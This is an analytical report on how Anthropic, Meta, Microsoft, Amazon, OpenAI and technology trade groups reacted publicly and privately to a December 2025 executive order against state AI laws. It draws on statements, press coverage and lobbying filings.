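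Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, another technology association, "welcomed the order", which suggests broader support than the quotation that follows. The council's president, Jason Oxman, said that it stood ready to help prepare the legislative recommendation, and Route Fifty quotes nothing from him about the Task Force or the grants. The day before the signing, Oxman had also spoken about the goal, urging Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework", according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

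ACT | The App Association wanted preemption but openly criticised the method. In *ACT The App Association Statement on Executive Order on State AI Laws* (2025), its president, Morgan Reed, argued that a patchwork of state laws would leave businesses in Utah without tools that businesses in Georgia had, but added that "a lengthy court fight over the constitutionality of an Executive Order isn't any better". The association is on the Senate committee's list of supporters along with Meta and Google. If that list does concern the moratorium, Reed's group supported overriding state laws through Congress and then criticised the attempt to do something similar without Congress, so support for the moratorium is a poor guide to what an organisation thought of the order.

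| Group | Reaction to the order | What it wanted from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| INCOMPAS | Praise, including for the BEAD condition | A "durable national framework" |
| NetChoice | Praise, with an offer of help on the First Amendment | Nationwide standards and a "clear rulebook" |
| TechNet | Praise, with a continuing role for states | A strong federal standard |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Praise for Trump's effort | A permanent national policy |
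| BSA | Support for a national standard only | Legislation based on consensus |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Support for a national standard only, in its president's own words | A bill based on the administration's recommendation |
| The App Association | Criticism of the likely court fight | A "risk-based national AI framework" |

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) may not have commented on the order, as searches found no statement from it. The day after the signing, CCIA (2025) published a release about a different executive order, on exports of American AI. CCIA (2026) did respond when the White House released its recommendations to Congress the following March.

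### From a group's statement to a member's position

The grade "support voiced by a trade group" requires evidence that the company belongs to a group that welcomed the order. The strongest evidence links Amazon to TechNet. *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a dossier by Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, cites a January 2022 list of TechNet's members that includes Amazon and Meta. By June 2026, David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief legal officer, sat on TechNet's executive council. Amazon gets this grade because it was associated with TechNet both before and after the order was signed.

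Meta gets the same grade with less confidence, because the membership list was almost four years old by December 2025. The grade is still plausible because Moore's complaint about conflicting state requirements closely resembles what Meta told the White House in the spring.

Microsoft's grade is "no comment". Microsoft may well belong to several of these groups, but the statements from NetChoice, INCOMPAS, the Chamber and BSA don't list their members, so the statements alone can't show that any of these groups spoke for it. The grade could rise to "support voiced by a trade group" if Microsoft is a member of TechNet or NetChoice. BSA membership would not be enough, because BSA welcomed only the call for legislation. xAI has no grade.

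Even confirmed membership in a trade group is weak evidence of a company's position on the lawsuits. Amazon also belongs to Chamber of Progress, another trade group, whose director of state government relations said in August that lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state". A company can agree with that and still doubt that the Justice Department should sue California. Zapolsky's seat on the council also doesn't show that he approved Moore's statement or saw it before TechNet released it.

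### Why a company might say nothing

Four explanations for the silence are plausible: the companies were satisfied with the order, they feared a reaction from states and the public, they doubted that the order was legal, or they routinely leave such matters to trade groups. These can overlap. Satisfaction is an opinion of the order, while the others are reasons not to speak, so a company could have been pleased but afraid to say so.

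The case that these companies were satisfied with the order begins with their interests. Dan Ives, a financial analyst at Wedbush Securities, called it a "major win" for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Override State AI Regulations*. But his list includes Anthropic, which objected to removing state laws before a federal standard existed, so being on the list is not evidence that a company approved. Trump told reporters that he had consulted numerous technology leaders about the order, but the only one Bloomberg Law reports him indicating was Tim Cook of Apple. Records showing that Meta, Microsoft or Amazon had asked for the order or commented on drafts would be much stronger evidence, as would a company's use of the order against a state. Meta's lobbying and political spending and xAI's lawsuits against state laws are relevant, though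 neither is a statement about the order.

Satisfaction alone also doesn't explain the silence, because a company pleased with a president's decision usually has good reason to thank him. Andreessen Horowitz did thank Trump. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, wrote that Trump's intervention "creates space for builders to focus on innovation while Congress finishes the job", according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

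Fear of a backlash could explain why Meta or Amazon would not say the same. They deal with millions of consumers and many state governments, while an investment firm has much less exposure to either. State officials were angry. Governor Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con". Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters, called the industry's push "shortsighted" and predicted that companies would "pay the price in the long run". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told Route Fifty that the order put the administration at odds with more than two-thirds of Americans.

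If fear was the reason, the same companies should be more willing to appear beside the White House when the cause is popular. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* provides some evidence of this. It reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, as part of Trump's effort to stop technology companies passing the cost of their electricity demand on to consumers. But the pledge needed signatures, and refusing would have been conspicuous, whereas the December order didn't call for any response from the companies. Private praise from a company that declined to comment publicly would be better evidence of fear.

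Doubt about the order's legality is a poor explanation for the companies' complete silence, because any of them could have done what BSA did and welcomed the call for legislation without mentioning the rest. Such doubt was common. KQED reported that observers widely expected legal challenges, and Reed's warning about a court fight shows that at least one industry group took them seriously. A company that expected the order to fail might not have wanted to be associated with it. But this explanation would need supporting evidence, such as a statement like OpenAI's footnote, in which the company said that preemption requires Congress, or an account of legal advice against endorsing the order.

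Routine practice is the simplest explanation for the silence, and it should probably be the default for Microsoft and Amazon. Companies pay trade groups partly so that they don't have to comment on every federal action themselves, and several of these groups issued statements on the day of the signing. Microsoft's absence from the Senate committee's list also supports this explanation if the list concerns the moratorium. That measure was an act of Congress and raised no question about presidential power, so doubts about the order's legality cannot explain the absence. Comparing December with the companies' behaviour after other presidential orders on AI would test this explanation. If Microsoft and Amazon usually issue their own statements, their silence this time was unusual and needs a more specific explanation.

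Routine practice explains Meta's silence less well. Meta had argued against state rules in its own name in the spring and was openly pushing to block them in August, so it did not generally leave this subject to trade groups. The most likely reasons for its silence in December are the public hostility to the order and the lack of any benefit from endorsing a measure that Trump had already decided to sign.

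## Anthropic: objection to removing state laws before a federal standard exists

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon left most public comment on the order to trade groups. Anthropic had argued about state AI laws in its own name throughout 2025, and had opposed the White House more openly than its rivals did. Like OpenAI and Google, it wanted a single national standard, but it opposed stopping states from acting before one existed. Brief searches found no statement from the company or its executives on the leaked draft or the signed order, though the searches could have missed a short post or a remark to a reporter.

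### A federal standard first, then preemption

Anthropic set out its position in July 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. It shared the administration's concern about a "burdensome patchwork of laws" and said that transparency rules should ideally come from a single national standard. But it said it would keep opposing proposals to prevent states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI systems, "if the federal government fails to act".

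Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the fullest account of this objection in early 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why Anthropic had opposed the 2025 moratorium when states were producing bills like one in Tennessee, which would make it an offence to knowingly train AI to give emotional support. Amodei called that bill "dumb", but said he objected to the moratorium because it would have stopped all state regulation of AI for ten years with "no apparent plan to do any federal regulation". He expects AI to create serious risks of bioterrorism, and of AI systems acting outside human control, well within that time. "I think preemption is fine," he said, provided that the federal government sets a standard that applies to everyone.

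Amodei's argument weighs the harm from bad state laws against the harm from having no rules. He pointed out that the vast majority of state bills never pass, and that officials often interpret a foolish law in a way that limits the damage. A decade without rules, however, could do harm that no later law would undo. He conceded that this was "not a perfect position", since states would pass some bad laws in the meantime. His point about officials is weaker than his point about bills. A company can't count on a state to ignore its own statute, and Amodei acknowledged that loose enforcement weakens good laws too.

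Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei first made this case in June 2025, in a New York Times article opposing a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast". According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a federal framework once Congress created one. Anthropic also lobbied against the moratorium. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* described this as unusual because most technology companies that disagreed with the administration had stayed friendly with it.

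After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. "Powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington," Anthropic (2025) wrote. The company said that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and that without a legal duty they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. It also asked for more detail about developers' tests than the bill required, and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It worried that the bill's threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model, might miss some powerful models.

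Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it".

### The quarrel with David Sacks

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* quotes his description of AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Clark also wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, he thought too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that society had to face the danger before it could "tame it and live together".

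Sacks replied on X the next day that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their advantage, for instance by winning rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. He also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" and was damaging start-ups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

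The claim that Anthropic is responsible for state AI legislation goes too far. Anthropic helped states pass laws, and Amodei later said it had played a part in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. But state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, on subjects including chatbots and hiring. Colorado passed its AI Act more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and that law addresses discrimination, which has little to do with the catastrophic risks Clark wrote about.

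Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that modest rules now could help AI avoid the restrictive reaction that the nuclear industry had faced. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder, had defended the company.

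Amodei (2025) replied a week after Sacks's post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Most of his first points were about where Anthropic agreed with the administration. He cited a two-year defence agreement worth $200 million, Anthropic's praise for the AI Action Plan and a "good conversation" with Trump at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. He reduced the dispute over state laws to "a single proposed amendment", the moratorium, which he said Anthropic and many other organisations had "respectfully disagreed with". Nextgov paraphrased this as Anthropic having joined "many other AI companies", which Amodei did not say.

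He wrote that Anthropic still wanted a federal standard, but that AI was moving so fast that "we can't wait for Congress to act". He also rejected the argument that state laws would give China the lead in AI. He thought selling advanced American chips to Chinese data centres was much more dangerous than one state law that applied only to the largest developers.

### Sacks's charge in the leaked draft

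Five weeks after Sacks's post, the draft executive order leaked. Its opening section contained a sentence that closely followed his wording.

| | Sacks on X, 14 October | Draft order, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame | Anthropic | Unnamed "sophisticated proponents" |
| Their method | A "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" | "A fear-based regulatory capture strategy" |
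| What they caused | "The state regulatory frenzy" | State AI laws, which they were "responsible for inciting" |
| The harm | Damage to start-ups | Standards that "hinder necessary AI development" |

The draft's wording is too close to Sacks's to be a coincidence. Axios reported, based on a summary of the draft, that Sacks was involved in most of the agency work the draft called for. That doesn't prove he wrote the sentence, since a colleague could have borrowed his language. The draft named no company, so the White House could have denied that it meant Anthropic, but few people who had followed the October quarrel would have believed that.

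The same section described SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law", based on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a significant catastrophic risk. Anthropic accepted that the risk was uncertain but had endorsed the law. Amodei argues that because nobody yet knows how serious the risks are, regulation should start with transparency. Developers would report what they find, and legislators could use that evidence to write narrower rules later. Uncertainty about the risk is a good reason to hold off on bans or technical mandates, but a weak reason to oppose a law whose main purpose is to collect information.

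Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* compares the two openings and shows that Trump signed a version without either passage. The signed opening added a remark that 50 sets of rules make compliance especially hard for start-ups, which the draft had not mentioned. The signed order also added a duty to consult Sacks about grants, which gave him a part in every section from 3 to 8.

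### What Anthropic said after the draft leaked

On 4 December, while the draft was circulating and a week before the signing, Amodei met Trump administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators in Washington (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). An Anthropic spokesperson said they discussed AI policy and export controls, and called the conversations "productive and substantive". Jones does not mention the draft order, so it is unclear whether Amodei raised it.

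Anthropic made its first relevant statement after the signing on 19 December, when it published the safety framework that SB 53 would require from January. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) identified it as the first major AI company to publish such a plan. In the accompanying post, Anthropic praised the law for stopping developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as their models grew more capable or competition intensified. It also asked for a federal transparency law "to ensure consistency across the country" and said it looked forward to working on one with Congress and the administration.

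In the post, Anthropic defended SB 53 but didn't mention the order or say that the federal government might soon act against the law. Eight days earlier, Trump had told the Commerce Department to draw up a list of "onerous" state laws, and a disclosure law like SB 53 was an obvious candidate.

Amodei's interview with Patel also took place after the signing, but Patel's question and Amodei's answer were about the moratorium. His general principle bears on the order, though he did not apply it to the lawsuits or the grant conditions. Anthropic repeated the principle in June 2026, when it asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

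On the scale for reactions to the order, Anthropic therefore belongs with OpenAI in "support for a national standard only". Anthropic had fought hardest against the moratorium, but all its known statements against preemption before the signing were about the moratorium or preemption in general, so they can't count as opposition to the order.

It is still reasonable to infer that Anthropic disliked the order. In the Federal Register text, Trump declares that "until such a national standard exists" his administration must act against the most onerous state laws, whereas Anthropic held that states should be free to act in the meantime. The order also lists children, free speech, copyright and communities as things a national framework should protect, but omits catastrophic risk, the subject of the standard Anthropic had proposed.

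The inference has limits because the order is not a moratorium. It calls for a federal bill, whereas Amodei objected that the moratorium came with no federal alternative. Section 6 also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. Anthropic might have welcomed that part if it had trusted the commission to write a strong standard and thought the commission had the authority to do so.

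### Possible reasons for holding back

Anthropic gave no public explanation for leaving the order out of its statements. It was most likely trying to repair its relations with the White House. Amodei had gone to Washington for that purpose the week before, and attacking an order that Sacks had championed would have undone some of that work. The company also had federal business to protect, including the defence agreement, its offer of Claude across the federal government for $1, and Claude's use on classified networks.

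The deletions gave Anthropic another reason to stay silent. If Trump had signed the leaked draft, he would have formally accused someone very like Anthropic of inciting state laws through fear, and silence would have been awkward. With the final text, the company could treat the order as a dispute that didn't involve it. No evidence shows that Amodei, who had meetings on 4 December, asked for the deletions.

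The December post fits fairly well with Amodei's account of how the company handles disagreement. "When we agree, we say so," he wrote in October. "When we don't, we propose an alternative for consideration." The post repeats Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, which is an alternative to suing states. But this approach can't fully explain the post, because in June Amodei had attacked the moratorium by name in a national newspaper. Senators had yet to vote then, and a public argument could change their minds. By 8 December Trump had announced that he would sign the order, and Anthropic had little prospect of talking him out of it.

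### Whether the stance serves Anthropic's business

In August 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks again accused Amodei of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow and that would shut out start-ups and open-source models. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Sacks warned that an AI regulator would work like the offices that issue American driving licences, with long queues of models waiting for approval, and that China would not accept such a constraint. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

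Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with revenue or training spending below a certain level, or covered only the most advanced models. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 he had also given a commercial reason, saying that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

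Amodei has the stronger argument on start-ups. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, about fourteen times the threshold. A start-up that grew large enough to lose the exemption could afford to publish a safety framework.

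The critics have a stronger case about Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic had published its own safety policy since 2023 and by its own account already followed the practices that SB 53 made compulsory. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic, while any large competitor that had disclosed less had to disclose more. That also makes it hard to see how SB 53 slowed Anthropic down, as Amodei's description of the company's proposals would suggest. Anthropic openly wanted the law to stop competitors from gaining an edge by disclosing less. A developer that sincerely feared a race to cut safety would want the same thing, so the benefit to Anthropic doesn't show what its motive was.

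Axios suggested that Anthropic's support for regulation might help it recruit researchers who care about safety but would not help it in Trump's Washington, where the federal government, a large customer, was making decisions about AI contracts. Axios also raised questions about both sides, noting that Sacks came from the Silicon Valley investment world, which had money at stake in how the government regulated AI, and that Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology that Clark said he feared.

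Kahn sided with Amodei on the effects of regulation. San Francisco's restaurants face many rules, and large chains probably find compliance easier, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and Amodei says the need for computing power tends to concentrate the AI industry.

Sacks's warning about queues does not apply to SB 53, which does not require developers to wait for approval. It has more force against Anthropic's June 2026 request that Congress require independent safety testing of companies' most powerful models. Whether such testing would create a queue depends on who does it and whether a company may release a model before the results are in.

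## What companies and their lobbyists did in private

Amodei's meetings in Washington a week before the signing were private, as were most contacts between frontier developers and officials that winter. What companies said in private could differ from their careful public statements. The evidence about these contacts varies in quality. Official filings, mainly the quarterly lobbying reports that companies submit to Congress, are reliable but vague. Named witnesses risk their reputations on what they say, but most of those who criticised the order worked for neither the White House nor a frontier developer. Anonymous sources may have been present, but readers can't check who they were or what they stood to gain.

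### The months before the signing

Bloomberg Law made the broadest claim about private lobbying when it wrote that the order "culminates months of lobbying" led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. It named no source, so the claim is the reporters' own judgement.

Other reporting supports the claim that companies lobbied hard, but mostly for an act of Congress. On 20 November, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described technology lobbyists and the administration as "aggressively pushing" lawmakers to put preemption into the defence bill. Anonymous sources familiar with the discussions said David Sacks and Steve Scalise were leading the effort. The effort had been behind the scenes until Trump publicly took up the cause on 18 November.

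None of these accounts describes OpenAI or Google asking the president to sue states or withhold their broadband money. Bloomberg Law reported that the White House "pivoted" to the order after the attempt to use the defence bill failed. The companies may have asked for the order, or it may have been the closest Trump could come to their request without Congress. The second explanation has more support, although the draft order leaked while the talks in Congress were still going on, so officials had been preparing the alternative for some time.

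Trump is a named source with first-hand knowledge, but his remark that he consulted technology leaders, apparently including Apple's Tim Cook, is vague. "Consulted" could mean anything from sharing a draft to a brief conversation, and Trump had just signed a contested order, which gave him good reason to suggest that business leaders were involved. Apple is also not one of the frontier developers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry, but Bloomberg Law doesn't report that he asked for the order.

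Some people who wanted preemption tried to stop or soften the order. By 5 December, three anonymous sources had told Axios that the order was under consideration again (*What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). In *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, Nguyen described lawyers, policy experts and political operatives on both sides of the preemption debate using their White House connections in the hope that someone would persuade Trump that such a swift and aggressive move was political suicide. Two anonymous people thought that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had the best chance of persuading him. Nguyen doesn't say whether any of those involved worked for a frontier developer.

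She quotes Doug Calidas, who handles government affairs for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and saw "a lot of division within the industry". He thought that experienced lobbyists, like those at Google and Microsoft, "know what the art of the possible is", and contrasted them with Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, who refused to compromise at all.

Calidas is an outsider, and his group, which often opposes the technology lobby, would benefit if the industry looked divided. He also said only that Google and Microsoft were realistic about what they could get, which is different from saying they opposed the order. Still, his remark is some evidence that Microsoft's public silence in December did not simply mean it was satisfied.

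### POLITICO's report of a split

POLITICO published the most detailed account of private discontent later in December. More than half a dozen people involved in the Washington discussions told its reporters that the order had undercut the industry's attempt to get a permanent law from Congress. Inside Telecom (2025) retold the report at length, and Ben's Bites, a technology news site, summarised it as technology lobbyists complaining about Sacks.

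In Inside Telecom's retelling, many technology companies agreed with the goal of one national framework but objected that the order had provoked governors, lawmakers and advocacy groups whose cooperation, or at least indifference, a bill would need to pass. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of Sacks, "He's made it a lot harder." He said the fights over preemption had drawn in children's safety groups and Republican governors and attorneys general. Several industry figures shared his concern, and most lobbyists considered the order politically risky and legally shaky.

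GMT8 Press' *The Trump administration vigorously promotes executive orders* (2025), a second paraphrase, adds that companies and lobbyists feared the order would disrupt a national strategy that had just made progress in California, which must refer to SB 53. Inside Telecom overstates the industry's support for that law. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had endorsed it, though OpenAI could accept it. If the paraphrase is accurate, some companies saw SB 53 as a possible starting point for a national deal, while the White House had targeted the law in its leaked draft.

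The lobbyists also wanted a rule that would last, but Trump seemed less concerned about that. He told guests at a holiday party that even if Congress did nothing, the order was "good for three years and two months", roughly the rest of his term. That would do little to reassure a company planning products and compliance for the 2030s.

It matters a great deal who was speaking. Apart from Governors Newsom and DeSantis, who attacked the order on behalf of their states, Inside Telecom names three critics:

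| Speaker | Position | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | President of Americans for Responsible Innovation | The order made a law harder to pass |
| Bilal Zuberi | Investor at Red Glass Ventures | Businesses dislike uncertainty, and any executive order has an uncertain future |
| Dorna Moini | Chief executive of Gavel, a legal software company | One rulebook would be welcome, but the order brought "whiplash" |

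None of these three represented a frontier developer. Carson was also a political opponent of part of the industry. He had launched a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, to counter one that AI investors and executives supported. Calidas works for Carson's organisation, so two of the named sources on the industry's divisions came from the same advocacy group.

The anonymous speakers could have included lobbyists for OpenAI, Google or Meta, but neither retelling identifies their employers. POLITICO's report is therefore good evidence that part of the technology lobby was angry, but it is too weak as evidence about any particular developer to change a company's grade on the scale of reactions.

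On Christmas Eve, AFP's *David Sacks* (2025) also reported that technology lobbyists worried Sacks had "torpedoed" any chance of effective national regulation. AFP named no lobbyists and may have been repeating POLITICO, so its report adds little independent support. The same profile also quotes public support for Sacks from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When The New York Times investigated Sacks's investments in companies that stood to gain from White House policy, Altman posted on X, "I am grateful we have him." He was defending Sacks and said nothing about the order.

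### The deal that failed in Congress

POLITICO's sources said negotiators in Congress had been working on a deal in which states would lose the power to enforce some AI laws, and Congress would pass new federal rules on child safety and frontier models. Several people involved said the White House had stopped the deal by refusing to compromise, and they mostly blamed Sacks. "David was unwilling to make that compromise," one of them said, adding that preemption was now "on life support".

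Such a trade would have given developers the removal of state laws, which the order could not provide. Legislators worried about leaving AI unregulated would have gotten federal rules in return for their votes. Frontier developers might have given up little. If the federal rules had resembled SB 53, the largest companies would have been accepting nationally what California was about to require of them anyway. But no account gives the terms of the frontier-model rules, so how much developers would have given up is a guess.

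Some earlier evidence supports the child-safety half of the deal. On 2 December, before the recriminations began, Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) cited a POLITICO report that Republican leaders were considering combining preemption with rules to protect children online. Only the later anonymous accounts support the frontier-model half. Axios described the failed proposal as overriding most state AI laws "without any additional federal regulatory framework", which fits the complaint that the White House had refused to offer anything in return.

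It is less clear that Sacks's refusal killed preemption in the defence bill. The measure also faced opposition from Republicans in Congress and the states, some of whom objected to taking power from the states at all. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Congress had rejected it despite intense pressure from Trump, the White House and the technology industry, so at least part of the industry was still pushing for it. The people who blamed Sacks had also just lost a negotiation, which gave them a reason to blame someone else.

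Scalise conceded on 2 December, nine days before Trump signed the order, that the defence bill was the wrong place for preemption. The signing therefore can't have destroyed that deal, though it could have made the next one harder. The leaked draft may have contributed to the deal's collapse, since it appeared during bipartisan talks and, according to Nguyen, people saw it as an aggressive attempt to concentrate power under Sacks.

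The next attempt came six months later, in June 2026, when the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). The NO FAKES Act would restrict unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who, according to IAPP, had dropped her own compromise on the 2025 moratorium after a day. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) called her support, which the White House had previously lacked, key to passing a bill.

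The lobbyists' December verdict now looks too gloomy, since the order had not ended all bargaining. Their complaint about Sacks also looks more believable, because the White House was now offering the kind of compromise he had reportedly refused. However, Stan's list of what Congress would get contains no rules for frontier models. Trump had dealt with those the week before in a separate order, which included voluntary testing of models before release. Two anonymous sources told Axios that officials would soon meet AI companies to discuss how to benchmark models under that order.

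### Lobbyists among the Democratic governors

While Trump was finalising the December order, several of the companies sent people to meet some of the officials it threatened. Moore and Shaw (2025), in *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO*, obtained an attendee list for the Democratic Governors Association's annual meeting. The closed-door meeting was held at a luxury resort in Phoenix on the weekend before the signing. Newsom and the governors of Michigan, Kentucky, Maryland and Arizona attended.

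The one person listed from OpenAI was Chan Park, its head of policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada, who had become its first federal lobbyist in 2023. Meta had two people listed, a lobbyist in Texas and Mona Pasquil Rogers, who ran its California public policy and had once advised Newsom. The list also included five people from Amazon, three from Microsoft, two from Google and two from Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Moore and Shaw name nobody from Anthropic or xAI.

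A leaked list is stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, because the people named on it could deny having been there. But it shows only who was due to attend, not whether anyone discussed the order or what Park would have said about it to Newsom. Companies routinely send staff to events like this, and they probably arranged to attend before the order came back under consideration that week.

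Moore and Shaw contrast the meeting with the response of Democratic governors, who had said little about the order while Republicans such as Ron DeSantis attacked it. That is not quite fair to New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who had criticised the leaked draft in November and accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations", according to Bloomberg Law. But in the week after the meeting, she proposed replacing much of the RAISE Act with terms closer to SB 53 and dropping its ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Nothing connects her proposal to the meeting, and Moore and Shaw don't list her among those present.

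The meeting is a sign that OpenAI, Google and Meta were hedging. They were lobbying Washington to override state laws while maintaining relations with the governors who signed them. That was sensible if they doubted that preemption would come soon, and it helps explain why they might not want to praise a president for suing those governors.

### What the lobbying reports show

Federal lobbying reports are the only official record of the companies' contacts with government. Each report gives the company's total lobbying spending for the quarter, the subjects it lobbied on and the parts of government it approached. Companies don't have to divide the spending by subject or state their positions, so a report may not show whether a company lobbied for or against the order.

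In the fourth quarter of 2025, when Trump signed the order, Meta spent $6.5 million on lobbying, up from $5.8 million in the third. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that the company lobbied on bills about AI regulation, children's online safety and chip exports. Anthropic's spending fell that quarter from $1.18 million to $1.1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It was the first quarterly fall since late 2023. Anthropic's figures show no sign of an expensive campaign against the order, though the company may still have objected to it privately.

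Fortune (2026) compared spending in the first quarter of 2026 with the year before:

| Company | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $8 million | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet | About $3.7 million | $4.13 million |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1.02 million |

Microsoft was among the big spenders on lobbying. It reported $10.1 million for 2025, slightly less than in 2024, and Alphabet reported $16.62 million, according to Raw Story.

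Published summaries of these filings don't identify any developer that listed the order, or preemption by name, as a subject. The full filings may be more specific, and Meta's entry on AI regulation could well include preemption. OpenAI's disclosures show that Park and his colleagues lobbied Congress, the Commerce Department and the White House on AI during 2025, as Moore and Shaw note. OpenAI therefore had direct access to the White House, which issued the order, and to the Commerce Department, which had to draw up the order's list of "onerous" state laws, but what OpenAI asked of them is not on record.

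Bloomberg Government's *The AI Industry Boom* (2026) described preemption as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025 and linked this to the moratorium in that year's budget bill. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put the total for the year at almost $130 million and named Microsoft, Meta and Google as the leading spenders. The defence bill, the order and arguments over chip exports all fell in the fourth quarter, so the quarterly figure doesn't show how much the companies cared about the order itself.

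The growth in lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic can't be confidently attributed to the order either. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that both companies set their own spending records in the first quarter of 2026. Both broke those records in the second, when Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). But both had also been expanding in Washington for other reasons. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) noted that Avenue Solutions, one of the three firms Anthropic had recently hired, mostly represents health care clients. Anthropic had just launched a health care product. The main subjects of its lobbying in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Lobbying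 on safety standards could include a federal law to replace state ones, but the label is too broad to be sure.

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Thirty of them worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies. This makes it harder to attribute an anonymous lobbyist's complaint to one company, since the lobbyist might have had two clients with different views.

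Issue One's Beckel told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". That outside opinion conflicts with what POLITICO's sources said, but both could be true if companies wanted relief from state laws and some of their lobbyists thought the order was a bad way to get it.

### Political money and preemption

Most company-linked election money had broader aims than preemption. The clearest exception is the network around Leading the Future, a super PAC that said it had raised $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly helped fund it, which shows where one of the company's most senior executives stood but is not a donation from OpenAI itself. In November 2025 an affiliate, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state ones, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Because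 the campaign was for legislation and began before Trump signed the order, it too is evidence of support only for preemption, not for the order.

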